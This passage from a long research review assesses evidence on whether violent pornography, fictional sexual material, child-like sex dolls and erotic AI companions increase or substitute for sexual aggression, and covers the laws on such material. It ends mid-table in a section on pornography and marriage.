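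Most regular viewers of pornography have probably seen violent pornography, if the term is defined broadly. An analysis of more than 4,000 scenes from two mainstream websites found physical aggression in 35 to 45 percent of them, most often spanking, slapping, gagging or hair-pulling. Yet 55 percent of the men in Dowling and Doherty's survey said they had never intentionally watched violent pornography before the past year. The men who said they had were probably those who had looked for it or were more willing to admit it, so the question measures a man's preferences as well as his exposure.

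Studies of more extreme material can find much larger links. De Roos and Ferrando (2025), in *Moderating Effects on the Link between Violent Pornography and Sexual Aggression*, surveyed 677 students in the Netherlands, about 200 of them men. How often the men had watched pornography in the past six months had almost no correlation with whether they had committed sexual aggression, but watching violent sex or rape scenarios had a correlation of 0.59 with it. That link was stronger among men who considered pornography realistic and absent among men whose friends firmly rejected myths about rape, such as the idea that victims exaggerate its effects.

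A correlation of 0.59 is surprisingly high, and the answers that produced it are odd. Almost a third of the men reported behaviour that met the study's definition of rape, and few reported only milder acts. The Australian Institute of Criminology (2024) cites a review of 78 studies of college men in the United States and Canada, in which an average of 29.3 percent had committed any sexual violence. Some Dutch respondents may have chosen extreme answers carelessly or as a joke, which would create a correlation between any two extreme items. De Roos and Ferrando removed people who finished in under five minutes, but that wouldn't catch everyone who did this.

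Other studies find little evidence of a link between ordinary pornography and sexual aggression in men. In *The Mediating Role of Rape Myths*, a study of college students, the frequency of watching pornography with real performers significantly predicted sexually aggressive behaviour in women but not in men. But the confidence interval for men included an effect as large as the one in women, so the study is weak evidence that the sexes differ or that there is no effect in men.

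Erotic chatbots, like pornography, vary widely in content. A companion can write an affectionate scene for one user and a coercive one for another. If content matters, the product's average effect would depend heavily on what users request and what the company allows.

### The confluence model

Neil Malamuth developed the confluence model over about four decades to explain why some men are sexually aggressive towards women. It centres on two characteristics. Hostile masculinity combines a distrustful, easily offended attitude towards women with sexual pleasure in controlling them. Impersonal sex is a preference for many partners and little emotional attachment.

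The model also covers how men develop these characteristics. As *Links between Aggressive Sexual Fantasies and Sexual Coercion* summarises it, childhood abuse leads to delinquent behaviour, which raises the risk of sexual aggression through impersonal sex, and psychopathic traits raise it through hostile masculinity.

The two characteristics then reinforce each other. Suppose that 2 percent of men who are low on both commit a sexually aggressive act in a given year, compared with 5 percent of men who are high on only one. If the risks simply added up, men who are high on both would have a rate of 8 percent. The model predicts a higher rate, perhaps 20 percent. (These numbers are invented.)

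Pornography, especially violent pornography, is a secondary factor in the model, like heavy drinking or friends who approve of coercion. Malamuth describes it as adding "fuel to the fire". Dowling and Doherty divide this idea into two claims. The first is that pornography strengthens hostile attitudes and impersonal sex, which in turn increase aggression. The second is that pornography affects men more if they are already high on both. In the invented example, heavy use might raise the rate from 20 to 30 percent among men who are high on both, but leave it at 2 percent among those who are low on both.

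If the second claim is correct, the weak average associations Ferguson and Hartley found don't refute the model. For example, if 5 percent of men are high on both characteristics, and heavy pornography use raises their rate of sexual aggression by 10 percentage points, the rate for all men rises by only half a point. The weak averages are evidence against a strong effect on ordinary men, but the model doesn't predict such an effect.

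Empathy may also protect some men. Herzberg and colleagues describe an earlier study in which men high on both characteristics were at much greater risk if they had little empathy. Those with high empathy had no distinct increase in risk.

### Tests of the model

Dowling and Doherty cite ten studies that tested whether the link between pornography and sexual aggression, or attitudes that support it, is stronger in higher-risk men. Five found the predicted pattern, four found no difference, and one found the opposite.

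Malamuth and colleagues produced three of the five supportive results, in 2000, 2007 and 2012. The 2012 study used a representative sample, but it measured acceptance of violence against women rather than violence itself. In a 2021 study of 1,148 American college men, Malamuth's team did not find the pattern. They did find support for the other claim, because extreme pornography use predicted sexual violence through hostile masculinity.

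The other two supportive results came from researchers who were re-examining the model. Baer, Kohut and Fisher (2015) found the predicted pattern but proposed that a strong sex drive accounted for effects that earlier researchers had attributed to pornography. A man with a strong sex drive will probably watch more pornography and also pursue sex more persistently. If he is hostile to women and indifferent to attachment, that persistence is more likely to become coercion. Heavy pornography use would then predict aggression mainly in high-risk men, even if the pornography had no effect on them. Baer and colleagues also found that men high on both characteristics were more likely to watch violent pornography, as we would expect if these men seek it out.

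Kohut and Fisher (2024) found the predicted pattern again, which makes it less likely that the original result was a fluke. But this replication can't show whether pornography or sex drive produces the pattern.

Kohut, Landripet and Štulhofer (2021) present the most direct challenge to the model. They followed two separate groups of Croatian adolescents over time, and in neither group was the link between pornography use and male sexual aggression stronger among higher-risk boys. Krahé and colleagues also cite Croatian longitudinal research as evidence against a direct link. These results deserve more weight than another one-off survey, but adolescents may not yet have stable attitudes to women, so the model could still be right about adult men.

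A man's reasons for watching pornography may also matter. In *The Confluence Model of Sexual Aggression*, Saqib and Davidson (2023) surveyed 412 men and found that sexual aggression was linked to both of the model's main characteristics and, independently of these, to using pornography to cope with bad moods. If that last link is causal, it would be a concern for AI companions, which offer comfort and sex in the same conversation. The link could equally arise because men who struggle with anger or distress are more likely both to watch pornography and to behave aggressively.

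### The Australian survey

Dowling and Doherty's own study is one of the most detailed recent tests. They analysed online survey answers collected in May and June 2023 from 1,915 heterosexual men aged 20 to 45. The men reported how often they had intentionally watched pornography before the past year, and whether they had committed sexual violence during that year. The reported viewing therefore came before the reported violence, although the men had to remember both.

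The definition of sexual violence was broad, ranging from penetrative sex without consent to repeatedly asking someone for a date after they had refused. Of the men, 12.7 percent reported at least one such act in the past year.

The table compares the raw percentages with estimates that control for other differences between the men, including self-control, their own experiences of sexual violence, abuse among family and friends, and sexual violence they had committed earlier.

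| Earlier viewing | Committed sexual violence in the past year, raw | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| Any pornography: never → ever | 10.1% → 13.1% | 12.4% → 13.2% |
| Any pornography: never → several times a day | 10.1% → 15.0% | 13.8% → 12.4% |
| Violent pornography: never → ever | 7.6% → 19.1% | 12.2% → 13.8% |
| Violent pornography: never → several times a day | 7.6% → 54.0% | 11.5% → 20.6% |

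The 54 percent figure is based on about 21 men, the 1.1 percent who watched violent pornography several times a day. About 11 of them reported sexual violence. After controls, each step up the seven-point frequency scale, such as from once a week to several times a week, raised the probability of sexual violence by 1.3 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 2.1). The estimate of 20.6 percent for the heaviest viewers extends this trend, so it depends mostly on data from men who watched much less.

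Even if the whole remaining link were causal, violent pornography would explain only a small part of the violence. The estimates imply that if none of the men had watched it before the past year, 11.5 percent would have committed sexual violence instead of 12.7 percent, a drop of about one perpetrator in eleven.

The true effect could be larger, because controlling for earlier sexual violence may remove part of it. If violent pornography contributed to a man's assault three years ago and he has behaved the same way since, the analysis attributes his recent behaviour to his record rather than to the pornography. But without this control, the estimate would include many men who were violent before they ever watched such material.

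If pornography substituted for sexual violence, men in the survey who watched more of it should report less violence than similar men who watched less. After controls, each step up in the frequency of watching any pornography was associated with a 0.2 percentage point lower probability of reporting sexual violence, with an interval from 1.1 points lower to 0.7 points higher. This is consistent with no effect or a modest effect in either direction. Because "any pornography" included violent pornography, the result doesn't isolate the effect of non-violent material.

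Dowling and Doherty then tested the confluence model's explanation and found that hostile sexism and an impersonal approach to sex together accounted for about 0.5 of the 1.3 percentage points. Each also accounted for about 0.5 on its own, so they seem to explain largely the same part of the link. *From Pornography Consumption to Sexually Violent Practices* found that sexual permissiveness explained about 29 percent of the link between men's pornography use and violent sexual practices.

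Dowling and Doherty conclude that violent pornography strengthened these attitudes, but their data can't establish this. They measured the men's attitudes and pornography use in the same survey, so the hostility may have led the men to the pornography instead. They acknowledge elsewhere that their design can't support causal claims.

The results for higher-risk men are inconclusive. Among men who had committed sexual violence before the past year, each step up in violent pornography use raised the probability of recent violence by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 1.1 among other men. The confluence model predicts a larger rise in the first group, but the interval for that group runs from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 4.9. Dowling and Doherty emphasise that, contrary to the model, attitudes explained about half of the link in men with no earlier violence and almost none of it in men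 who had been violent. But the estimate for previously violent men is so imprecise that attitudes could explain most of the link for them too.

The sample is another weakness. Only 2.2 percent of invitations to one of the two survey panels led to a completed questionnaire, and men who agree to answer questions about pornography and sexual violence may be unusual.

### Why researchers dispute laboratory measures

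Random assignment rules out selection, but the experiments have given mixed results. Dowling and Doherty describe a 1995 meta-analysis by Allen, D'Alessio and Brezgel, which found that volunteers who had just viewed pornography, particularly violent pornography, were more aggressive in non-sexual ways, more likely to say they would commit sexual violence, and more accepting of it. Ferguson and Hartley's later analysis of experiments found only small increases in aggression, which were not statistically significant for either violent or non-violent material. Results for violent material also varied considerably between experiments.

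The main objection is that the laboratory stand-ins may not reflect sexual violence. Pressing a button to give a stranger an electric shock is very different from coercing a partner. The experimenter supplies the button and implies that using it is acceptable, while a man who commits rape ignores a refusal and risks prison. Defenders can correctly reply that a stand-in doesn't have to resemble the real behaviour if the same influences affect both. But showing that they do requires evidence from outside the laboratory, where selection is again a problem.

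The laboratory results also have a simpler explanation called excitation transfer, in which physical arousal from one source intensifies a person's reaction to something else. In some experiments, pornography increased aggression only in volunteers whom the researchers had provoked beforehand. An angry volunteer who is still aroused from the film may interpret the arousal as more anger. The effect could be real even if the volunteer learned nothing about women or consent, and it would fade with the arousal.

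The experiments also miss any benefit from satiation, because men who watch pornography at home usually masturbate, while laboratory volunteers generally don't.

### Why selection remains unresolved

Selection alone can produce a large gap in sexual aggression between men who watch violent pornography and men who don't. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 men, 1,000 have a sexual interest in coercion. Twenty percent of these 1,000 men commit sexual aggression each year, whether or not they watch violent pornography, and 800 of them watch it. Five percent of the other 9,000 men commit sexual aggression each year, again whether or not they watch it, and 1,000 of them do.

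The 1,800 viewers would then include 210 aggressors (11.7 percent), and the 8,200 non-viewers would include 440 (5.4 percent). Viewers would be more than twice as likely to be aggressive, even though the pornography had no effect on anyone. In the Australian survey, the raw gap between men who had and had not watched violent pornography was similar, and most of it disappeared after controls.

The remaining association could still come from selection, because hardly any survey records what aroused a man before he first saw pornography, and adults may not remember accurately. Dowling and Doherty's measure of hostile sexism did not cover sexual interest in dominating women, which is part of hostile masculinity and an obvious reason to choose violent material.

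Longitudinal studies help, and researchers have begun to do more of them. Bhuptani, Cashin and Orchowski (2025) followed college men over time in *The Impact of Violent Pornography on Sexual Coercive Behaviors Among College Men*. Dowling and Doherty include it among a handful of studies that examined whether attitudes explain the link, with mixed results. *Associations Between Pornography Use Frequency and Intimate Partner Violence Perpetration* followed young couples for two years, long enough to observe changes that a laboratory study would miss. But it focused on how often people used pornography, which seems to matter less than what they watch.

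Even a good longitudinal study can't rule out that a growing interest in coercion leads a man first to violent pornography and later to assault. Ruling this out would require an instrumental variable that shifts men's exposure to violent content, and none of these studies of individual men has one.

Selection and socialisation can also operate together. *The Relationship between Pornography use and Harmful Sexual Attitudes and Behaviours*, a literature review, suggests that the relationship between pornography use and aggression towards women may be circular. A hostile man might choose violent material, become slightly more hostile and then choose more of it. It would then be hard to say how much of the link is due to selection, because the material would mainly affect the men who had selected it.

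If selection explains the whole link, a taste for violent pornography could still be a sign of risk, but a weak one. In Estévez-García and colleagues' survey, if one person who had committed sexual violence and one who hadn't were picked at random, the first would have the higher score for violent content about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Even so, most people with high scores may still have committed no sexual violence. In the Australian survey, about four in five men who had intentionally watched violent pornography reported no sexual violence in the past year, even under a definition that included pestering someone for a date.

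## Whether fantasy material contains extreme interests or feeds them

Hostile men may choose violent pornography because they already like it, but that doesn't explain where the taste came from. According to the content progression thesis, ordinary pornography creates it, because users get used to what they watch and need something stronger. The most direct test so far found no such progression among teenage boys, although many people who struggle to control their pornography use say it happened to them. Studies of sex doll owners are the closest evidence on whether fiction satisfies or strengthens a harmful interest that someone already has, but they are too weak to answer the question. Most of the legal reasons for banning sexual material that depicts minors don't depend on the answer.

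### Where the progression thesis came from

Most early experimenters showed volunteers pornography once and measured its effects almost immediately, as Zillmann noted in *Effects of Prolonged Consumption of Pornography* (1986). A change in taste would take longer to appear. In an experiment published the same year, Zillmann and Jennings Bryant showed volunteers an hour a week of either ordinary non-violent pornography or innocuous films for six weeks. Two weeks after the last session, they left each volunteer alone with a choice of videotapes. Volunteers who had seen the pornography had little interest in more of the same kind and tended to choose tapes of bondage, sadomasochism or bestiality instead. The effect was strongest among men who were not students and much weaker among women.

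The researchers decided who watched pornography during the six weeks, so selection can't easily explain the result, but boredom can. Someone who has watched six hours of similar films may pick whatever looks unfamiliar, especially when it's free and they're alone. That is a real effect of exposure, but a single choice from a small selection doesn't show a lasting preference. The unusual tapes also included both consensual practices and bestiality, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether interests shift towards coercion.

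Seigfried-Spellar and Rogers (2013), in *Does deviant pornography use follow a Guttman-like progression?*, surveyed 630 internet users to look for progression. On a Guttman scale, anyone who has reached a higher level has also reached the lower ones. In the survey, 254 people reported using legal adult pornography, alone or with other kinds, 54 reported using animal pornography, and 33 reported using child sexual abuse material. Those who used child sexual abuse material usually used the other kinds as well. Respondents who had started using adult pornography at a younger age were more likely to have used the illegal or deviant kinds.

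A step-by-step pattern across a group doesn't show that any one person moved through the steps. Most yacht owners also own a car, but owning a car doesn't lead people to buy yachts. Someone with a strong or indiscriminate interest in sex might start early and go on to look at everything, without the early start causing the later viewing. The groups are also small. Thirty-three people are about 5 percent of the sample, which is a high rate of admission for a serious crime, and a few careless or joking answers could have changed the result.

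### Following the same people over time

To detect change in a person, researchers have to question them more than once. For *Testing the content progression thesis*, Landripet, Buško and Štulhofer (2019) surveyed 248 boys from high schools in and around Zagreb, who were 16 on average at the start. Each boy answered at least three of five questionnaires over two years, reporting how often he used pornography and whether the material he usually used showed someone who appeared to be coerced or someone in pain.

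The analysis estimated each boy's starting level and rate of change on both measures. If the thesis is right, coercive or violent content should become more popular over time, and fastest among boys whose pornography use grows fastest. Instead, the share of boys who preferred such content fell from 8.1 percent in the first questionnaire to a low of 4.6 percent in the fourth, while pornography use rose slightly. Changes in the two measures were not significantly related.

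Less reassuringly, boys who used pornography often at the start had a smaller decline in their preference for such content (a correlation of 0.40). Landripet and colleagues suggest that this is because heavy users have more varied tastes. Heavy use could also have kept a few boys interested in such material after others lost interest, which would be a weak form of the escalation thesis.

The main weakness is that few boys could have shown an effect. If all 248 had answered, 8.1 percent would be about 20 boys and 4.6 percent about 11. The sample was too small to examine the heaviest users separately, and two years may be too short. For ethical reasons, the researchers asked the teenagers only two yes-or-no questions about content, so they could not detect a move towards other kinds of extreme material. The boys' idea of what looks coercive may also have changed as they gained sexual experience.

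In *Do Porn Users Seek Out More Extreme Content Over Time?*, a commentary for the Kinsey Institute, Lehmiller (2020) takes these results as evidence against comparing pornography with a drug, since users don't seem to build up tolerance. That conclusion goes further than the data, because the boys were never asked whether the same material aroused them less than before. A user with growing tolerance could also spend more time on ordinary pornography instead of looking for violence.

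Averages can also hide some people's increases and others' decreases. Landripet and colleagues describe an 18-month study by Doornwaard and others in which average pornography use barely rose. Among the boys, 22 percent went from almost no use to much more, while another 20 percent started with fairly high use and cut down. The study measured how often they used pornography, not what they watched, but tastes could diverge in the same way.

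Trends in uploaded videos also count against a general drift toward stronger material. Shor and Seida examined videos uploaded to Pornhub over about a decade and found no consistent increase in violent content. If most viewers wanted stronger material every year, we would expect uploads to become stronger too. But young people with no settled tastes join the audience all the time, so the average could stay the same even if individual viewers' tastes became more extreme.

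### More time or stronger content

Ince, Albertella and colleagues (2024), in *Problematic pornography use and novel patterns of escalating use*, asked 1,356 American and 944 British men who used pornography about the two forms of tolerance separately. Both were rare for most men. On a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (almost all the time), the average was about 2.4 for needing more and more pornography and about 2.5 for turning to more extreme material because the old kind was less satisfying.

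The researchers then estimated how closely each answer was related to problematic use, meaning difficulty controlling the habit, while holding the other answers constant. Needing more pornography had the strongest link, at 0.46 in both samples. Binge frequency was next, at only 0.06 and 0.14, so turning to more extreme content had little direct connection with problematic use. But turning to more extreme content was linked to needing more pornography (about 0.4), which could connect it to problematic use indirectly.

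Needing more of something and struggling to control it are similar complaints, so some of the 0.46 may come from overlapping questions. But the pattern was the same when Ince and colleagues removed the two questions about using too much and failing to cut down. A more basic limit is that each man answered only once, so a man who says he "gradually" moved to extreme material is both remembering a change and explaining it.

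Interviews give more detail about such changes. In *Online Sex Addiction*, a study of men seeking treatment, 14 described spending more and more time on online sexual activities. Some said that pictures had stopped working and they had needed something stronger, while three said they had developed no tolerance. Problematic users in *Clarifying and extending our understanding of problematic pornography use* also described spending more time and needing stronger material, and few attributed this to sexual exploration. In *The Lived Experiences of Men Who Engage in Online Child Sexual Exploitation*, men who had offended online commonly recalled moving from legal pornography to more extreme material as they became desensitised.

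These accounts make it plausible that progression happens to some people. They can't show how often, because the researchers interviewed only people for whom things had gone wrong. Someone who watched the same pornography for ten years and then lost interest would not be in any of the three studies. Men who have offended also have a reason to blame the pornography rather than an interest in children they already had.

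*Crossing the Line* (De Roos and Willkomm, 2026), a recent attempt to measure escalation in the general population, doesn't help much. It surveyed 228 men aged 18 to 35 and scored each man's escalation for 20 kinds of pornography. Each score was how often he viewed that kind (0 to 4) multiplied by how far it fell short of being very arousing to him (also 0 to 4), on the theory that a desensitised user keeps watching things that no longer excite him.

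A man who always watches one kind of ordinary pornography and finds it moderately arousing would score 4 × 2 = 8. A man who has moved on to violent material, always watches it and finds it very arousing would score 4 × 0 = 0, although he is the person the thesis describes. The most mainstream categories had the highest average scores, and even these were only about 3 out of 16. The measure seems to pick up routine or half-interested viewing more than escalation, and de Roos and Willkomm acknowledge that a real test would have to follow people over time.

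### Curiosity and coercion

Moving to new material is much more common than moving to coercive material. In a 2016 survey by Wéry and Billieux, 49 percent of men said they had at least sometimes looked for sexual content or taken part in online sexual activities that previously hadn't interested them or had disgusted them. This is good evidence that tastes broaden, but the question didn't distinguish a man who became curious about a costume from one who became curious about rape.

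Unusual interests are also widespread among people who harm nobody. Stefanska, Longpré and Rogerson (2022), in *Relationship Between Atypical Sexual Fantasies, Behavior, and Pornography Consumption*, surveyed 139 adults in Britain. Nearly half of the women had moderate or strong fantasies about being dominated, and a third of the men had such fantasies about dominating someone. The sample is small and came from social media and a paid survey site, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, counting every such interest as extreme would mean classifying a large part of the population as having escalated.

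Age can produce a similar change. According to Landripet and colleagues, a study by Vandenbosch found that older adolescents saw more dominance-themed pornography, while younger ones saw more affection-themed pornography. Use of violent pornography was unrelated to age. The shift towards dominance could be progression, or it could come from teenagers learning more about sex.

A user's increasingly varied requests to an erotic AI companion are weak evidence of danger. A repeated move towards scenes in which someone refuses and the user continues would be stronger evidence, though most people who write such scenes, like most people who watch violent pornography, may never hurt anyone.

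### Fiction without performers

Animated pornography resembles an erotic chatbot in that it needs no performers and can show things that nobody could film. *The Mediating Role of Rape Myths* studied 906 heterosexual students who had used animated pornography, which it defined to include written and audio material about animated characters. Frequency of use correlated with sexually aggressive behaviour at 0.13 in men and 0.15 in women, equivalent to about 2 percent of the variation in aggression. Time spent per session had no direct link with aggression.

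The connection with aggression disappeared when the analysis included belief in rape myths. Animated pornography may teach these beliefs, or people who hold them may prefer it. The researchers warn that they can't separate the effect of animation from that of pornography in general, because they asked about both but did not test them together. It is also unclear how many men took part, since the abstract lists 533 men and 373 women and a table lists the reverse.

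The link in men was significant only for animated pornography, but that doesn't show that animation is worse. For frequent users, the estimate was 0.40 for animated material (confidence interval 0.11 to 0.70) and 0.15 for the other kind (−0.09 to 0.40). The intervals overlap so much that the true effects could be equal.

De Roos and Willkomm found that men who scored high on a "niche" group of categories, which included animated pornography, were more likely to have searched for or come across illegal material involving minors. But only two men in the survey said they had searched for material depicting children, so the correlation depends almost entirely on them. The niche score was also partly based on answers about pornography with people under 18, so some of the association is built into the measure. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that animated pornography leads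 people to illegal material.

### The outlet argument

Substitution would be most valuable for people whose sexual interests would harm someone if they acted on them. The outlet argument is that a doll, a story or a chatbot could let them satisfy the interest without a victim. The opposing argument is that each use rehearses and rewards the interest, making it stronger or making it seem acceptable.

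*Exploring the Ownership of Child-Like Sex Dolls* (Harper and Lievesley, 2022) uses a model by the psychologist Michael Seto to explain how an outlet such as a doll could either contain a sexual interest in children or feed it. In the model, some factors, such as a sexual interest in children or a high sex drive, motivate an offence. Others, such as antisocial traits, drunkenness or stress, make it easier to act on the motive. An outlet might weaken the motive by satisfying it or strengthen it by repetition, and it might also supply excuses that make an offence easier to justify.

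The model also suggests that an outlet would have limited benefit. A man with a strong interest but good self-control probably won't offend whether or not he has an outlet. The men most likely to offend also tend to be antisocial or impulsive, and an outlet doesn't change those traits. Desbuleux and Fuss (2024) point out in *Child-like sex dolls* that many people who abuse children have no particular sexual preference for them. An outlet designed around that preference would not address their behavior.

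In a 2018 review, Neil Malamuth applied the confluence model to pornography depicting children or non-consenting adults and argued that this material, too, adds risk mainly in men who are already predisposed. If he is right, that weakens the outlet argument, because people propose the outlet for these same men. But tests of the model with adult pornography have given mixed results, and the men Malamuth considers predisposed are also hostile and antisocial, which many people with a sexual interest in children are not.

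Supporters of the outlet argument sometimes point to men convicted of online offences. In a 2011 meta-analysis, Seto, Hanson and Babchishin found that only about 2 percent of these men committed a known sexual offence against a person during follow-ups of one and a half to six years. This is evidence against the idea that viewing illegal images usually leads to abuse soon afterwards. But it is poor evidence that viewing them prevents abuse, because the men had just been arrested and punished, and most abuse never reaches the police. In studies that relied on the men's own accounts, about half admitted to an earlier sexual offence against a person.

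### Studies of sex doll owners

Harper and Lievesley's review *Sex Doll Ownership* (2020) found almost no research on the people who own sex dolls. The published arguments mostly reflected their writers' philosophical positions. Harper and Lievesley then ran an anonymous online survey, which produced the first comparisons of owners and non-owners.

They and a colleague, Wanless, compared 158 owners of adult dolls with 135 non-owners. The owners reported less willingness to commit sexual aggression, but they were more likely to regard women as unknowable and had lower sexual self-esteem. The two groups were similar in most other respects.

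The second comparison was between 85 men who owned a child-like doll and 120 men who were sexually attracted to children but owned no doll. Harper and Lievesley recruited the men through doll owners' forums, social media and peer-support forums, and asked them whether they had committed various sexual offences since the age of 18.

| Offence since age 18 | Non-owners who answered yes | Owners who answered yes |
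|---|---|---|
| Sex without the other person's consent | 8 of 101 | 10 of 74 |
| Sexual contact with someone under 16 | 16 of 102 | 15 of 74 |
| Obtaining or viewing sexual images of children | 63 of 101 | 36 of 74 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but the groups were too small to show that the rates were equal. The rate of contact with someone under 16 was 20 percent among owners and 16 percent among non-owners. A 95 percent confidence interval for the difference, calculated from these counts, runs from about 7 percentage points lower among owners to 16 points higher. The questions also covered the men's whole adult lives, so an owner could have committed an offence years before he bought a doll.

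The men could also answer a questionnaire about their interest in sexually abusing a child, scored from 1 to 7. Owners scored lower overall than non-owners (2.1 against 3.0) and expressed less intention to act (1.4 against 2.1). Only 38 owners and 41 non-owners completed it, fewer than half of the sample, and the men who skipped it may have had more to hide. Nobody has shown that scores on this questionnaire predict abuse.

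A further analysis used 20 characteristics at once to distinguish owners from non-owners, but its results are hard to trust. In the simple comparison, owners anticipated slightly less enjoyment of abuse than non-owners, but in this analysis greater anticipated enjoyment multiplied the odds of being an owner by 63. Estimates often become this unstable when a model has many related variables and few people. The difference in intention to act was no longer significant. Harper and Lievesley conclude that their data support neither the idea that dolls protect children nor the idea that they increase risk.

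That conclusion is reasonable, but "no evidence of increased risk" is a weak finding when the study could easily have missed an increase. The men also knew that legislators were debating whether to ban the dolls, which gave owners a reason to appear harmless. Even a reliable difference could reflect which men buy dolls rather than the dolls' effect on them, since buyers might be unusually determined to avoid harming a child or unusually willing to act on their interest.

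Later studies asked owners how they had changed since getting a doll. In an online survey by Desbuleux and Fuss, owners reported masturbating less and using less pornography. Men attracted to children reported a greater reduction in compulsive sexual behaviour than other owners, and some said that their interest in real children had decreased. Substitution predicts these results, but satisfied owners would also be inclined to report them. Owners could also be mistaken, since players of violent games believe in the same kind of relief but do not become less aggressive.

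Desbuleux and Fuss also interviewed users of child-like dolls, mostly in Germany, about the effects of a ban. Few had given up their dolls. A minority said that their risk of offending had risen because they had lost an outlet. That claim deserves investigation, but the people making it had a strong interest in reversing the law, and nobody compared their behaviour before and after the ban.

None of these studies followed people from before they bought a doll. Harper and Lievesley recommend recruiting buyers when they make the purchase and questioning them regularly afterwards, though they note that this would be difficult where buying a doll is a crime.

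### Why the law doesn't depend on substitution

Sexual images of real children are illegal in most countries mainly because they harm the children shown, whatever their effect on viewers. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the US Supreme Court allowed states to ban the distribution of such material because producing it harms a child and its circulation prolongs the harm. That harm would remain even if every viewer became less likely to offend. The same reasoning applies to an AI-generated image that shows a recognisable child. Realistic fakes with no identifiable child can still waste the time of police trying to find real victims.

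Purely fictional material has no such victim, so legislators need other reasons. Desbuleux and Fuss identify three in laws on child-like dolls:

- preventing the sexual abuse of children;
- preventing people from coming to see such abuse as normal;
- protecting public morals.

Only the first reason depends directly on how the doll affects its owner. The second concerns society as a whole, so a study of owners could not refute it. For example, the legal scholar Chatterjee argues that a legal trade in child-like dolls would encourage people to portray children as sexual objects. The third does not depend on evidence of harm, which is why critics object to it most.

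As of 2024, according to Desbuleux and Fuss, countries took different approaches to the dolls.

| Country | Law on child-like sex dolls |
|---|---|
| Australia | Explicit ban on possession, import and export since 2019, with up to 15 years in prison |
| Germany | Explicit ban since 2021 |
| Denmark | Explicit ban on possession and distribution since 2022 |
| Norway | Illegal under an existing law on sexual depictions of children |
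| United Kingdom | Import, distribution and sale illegal under existing laws, but possession legal |
| Canada | Existing obscenity and child pornography laws can cover import and sale |
| United States | No federal ban, but bans in some states |

Where a law does rest on preventing abuse, the main disagreement is over which side has to prove its case. The philosopher Litska Strikwerda would ban child-like dolls and robots unless evidence shows that they protect children. John Danaher, another philosopher, leans towards careful experiment while the evidence is missing, but accepts that some acts may be wrong enough to restrict anyway. A 2019 report for the Australian Institute of Criminology found no studies on whether the dolls increase or reduce abuse, but called it "reasonable to assume" that they could increase it. Harper and Lievesley object that the report treated one untested theory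 as more credible than the other.

Courts have divided on the same point. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on realistic images made without real children, because the government had shown only an indirect link to abuse. The court also used a substitution argument, reasoning that producers would not risk abusing children if computer images would do. Congress responded in 2003 with a law that covers obscene depictions of minors, including drawings. In *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada largely upheld a ban on possessing child pornography, accepting a reasonable fear of harm to children as enough without scientific proof. It made an exception for written or drawn material that people create alone and keep only for themselves.

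Canada's law also covers some written material, so a chatbot that produces only text may still fall under such laws. A 2009 act bans possession of certain non-photographic sexual images of children in England and Wales. A company with users in many countries can most easily comply by following the strictest rule everywhere.

Companies also have practical reasons for rules such as OpenAI's, which forbids its models to produce sexual content involving minors, including in fiction. A chatbot can't distinguish a user who is trying not to offend from one who is planning to, and it may not detect that a user is a child. If the company guesses wrong, someone outside the conversation could suffer. The benefit is unproven, so even someone who thinks the outlet argument has a fair chance of being right could support the ban.

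The line can still be hard to draw. Desbuleux and Fuss report that doll owners were unsure whether the German ban covered small dolls with adult features, and some American proposals failed partly because their definitions were too vague. A chatbot persona with a stated adult age and childish behaviour raises the same problem.

### The clinical objection

Some clinicians and sex researchers think the bans could leave children less safe. The psychologist James Cantor points out that masturbation is the only sexual outlet for some people, and that dolls could also meet a need for emotional closeness. Desbuleux and Fuss add that stigma can isolate people who have never offended, which can make it harder for them to control their behaviour. They also argue that bans prevent the research that could settle the question.

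Their strongest evidence is that existing treatment may not work well. They cite a six-year follow-up of men from Germany's Dunkelfeld project, which offers confidential therapy to people attracted to children. Of these men, 85.7 percent reported committing new sexual offences after therapy. In 95.8 percent of those cases the offence was using abuse images, and in 4.2 percent it was abusing a child. The percentages would fit a group of only 28 men, and there was no untreated comparison group, so the figures don't show that the therapy failed. They do suggest a specific use for fiction as an outlet. If it replaced images of real abuse, it would reduce demand for those images even if the men were no less likely to abuse children themselves.

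Desbuleux and Fuss suggest that researchers test dolls within treatment programmes, under close supervision and with a special licence, much as doctors supply substitutes to people addicted to drugs. They do not propose open sale. Clinicians would know who the patients were, measure their risk repeatedly and stop if it increased. A commercial erotic companion has none of these safeguards, so even a successful trial would not justify a company offering such material to the public.

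## Whether pornography and AI companions replace human partners

Erotic AI companions can affect the relationships of almost anyone who uses them, but they can prevent sexual violence only among the few users who would otherwise commit it. Research on pornography provides little evidence that it stops men from marrying, though men who watch more of it tend to have less satisfied partners. People who use AI for companionship report lower well-being than other chatbot users, but a three-week randomised trial found no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships.

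### What the user would otherwise have had

In Dowling and Doherty's Australian survey, about 87 percent of men reported no sexual violence in the past year, so an AI companion could not have reduced violence among them. But nearly all of them presumably had a partner, friends or at least a chance of meeting someone, so a companion could have changed how much time they spent with other people.

Whether such a change is harmful depends on what the companion replaces. If a man chats with an AI persona every night instead of talking to his wife, both of them probably lose something. If a woman leaves a violent boyfriend because talking to a chatbot made her realize she could be treated kindly, she is better off, even though it would appear in a survey as another break-up. For someone who would otherwise have watched television alone, the chatbot may make little difference.

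The effect can also change with time. Loneliness is unpleasant, but it pushes people to meet others. An AI companion that relieves it could make someone happier this month but leave them single for longer than they wanted.

### Pornography and marriage

*Are Pornography and Marriage Substitutes for Young Men?* (Malcolm and Naufal, 2014) starts with an economic model of a man deciding whether to marry. Cheap pornography makes single life more attractive, so he becomes choosier about a wife. But it also makes marrying less risky, because life after a divorce would be more bearable, and he can still watch it if he marries. In the model, cheaper pornography could therefore raise or lower the marriage rate.

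To find out which happens, they used answers from 1,512 men aged 18 to 35 in the 2000, 2002 and 2004 rounds of the General Social Survey, a large American survey. Of these men, 41 percent were married and 7 percent said they had looked at a pornographic website in the past 30 days. After they controlled for age, income, education, work, religious attendance and moving home, men who had looked at one were about 7 percentage points less likely to be married than those who had not.

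Malcolm and Naufal acknowledge that married men may simply have less privacy. They therefore used the size of the place where each man lived as an instrumental variable, because cities had faster and cheaper internet. The estimates then became much larger.

| Method | Uses city size as an instrument | Estimated effect of viewing pornography on the probability of being married |
|---|---|---|
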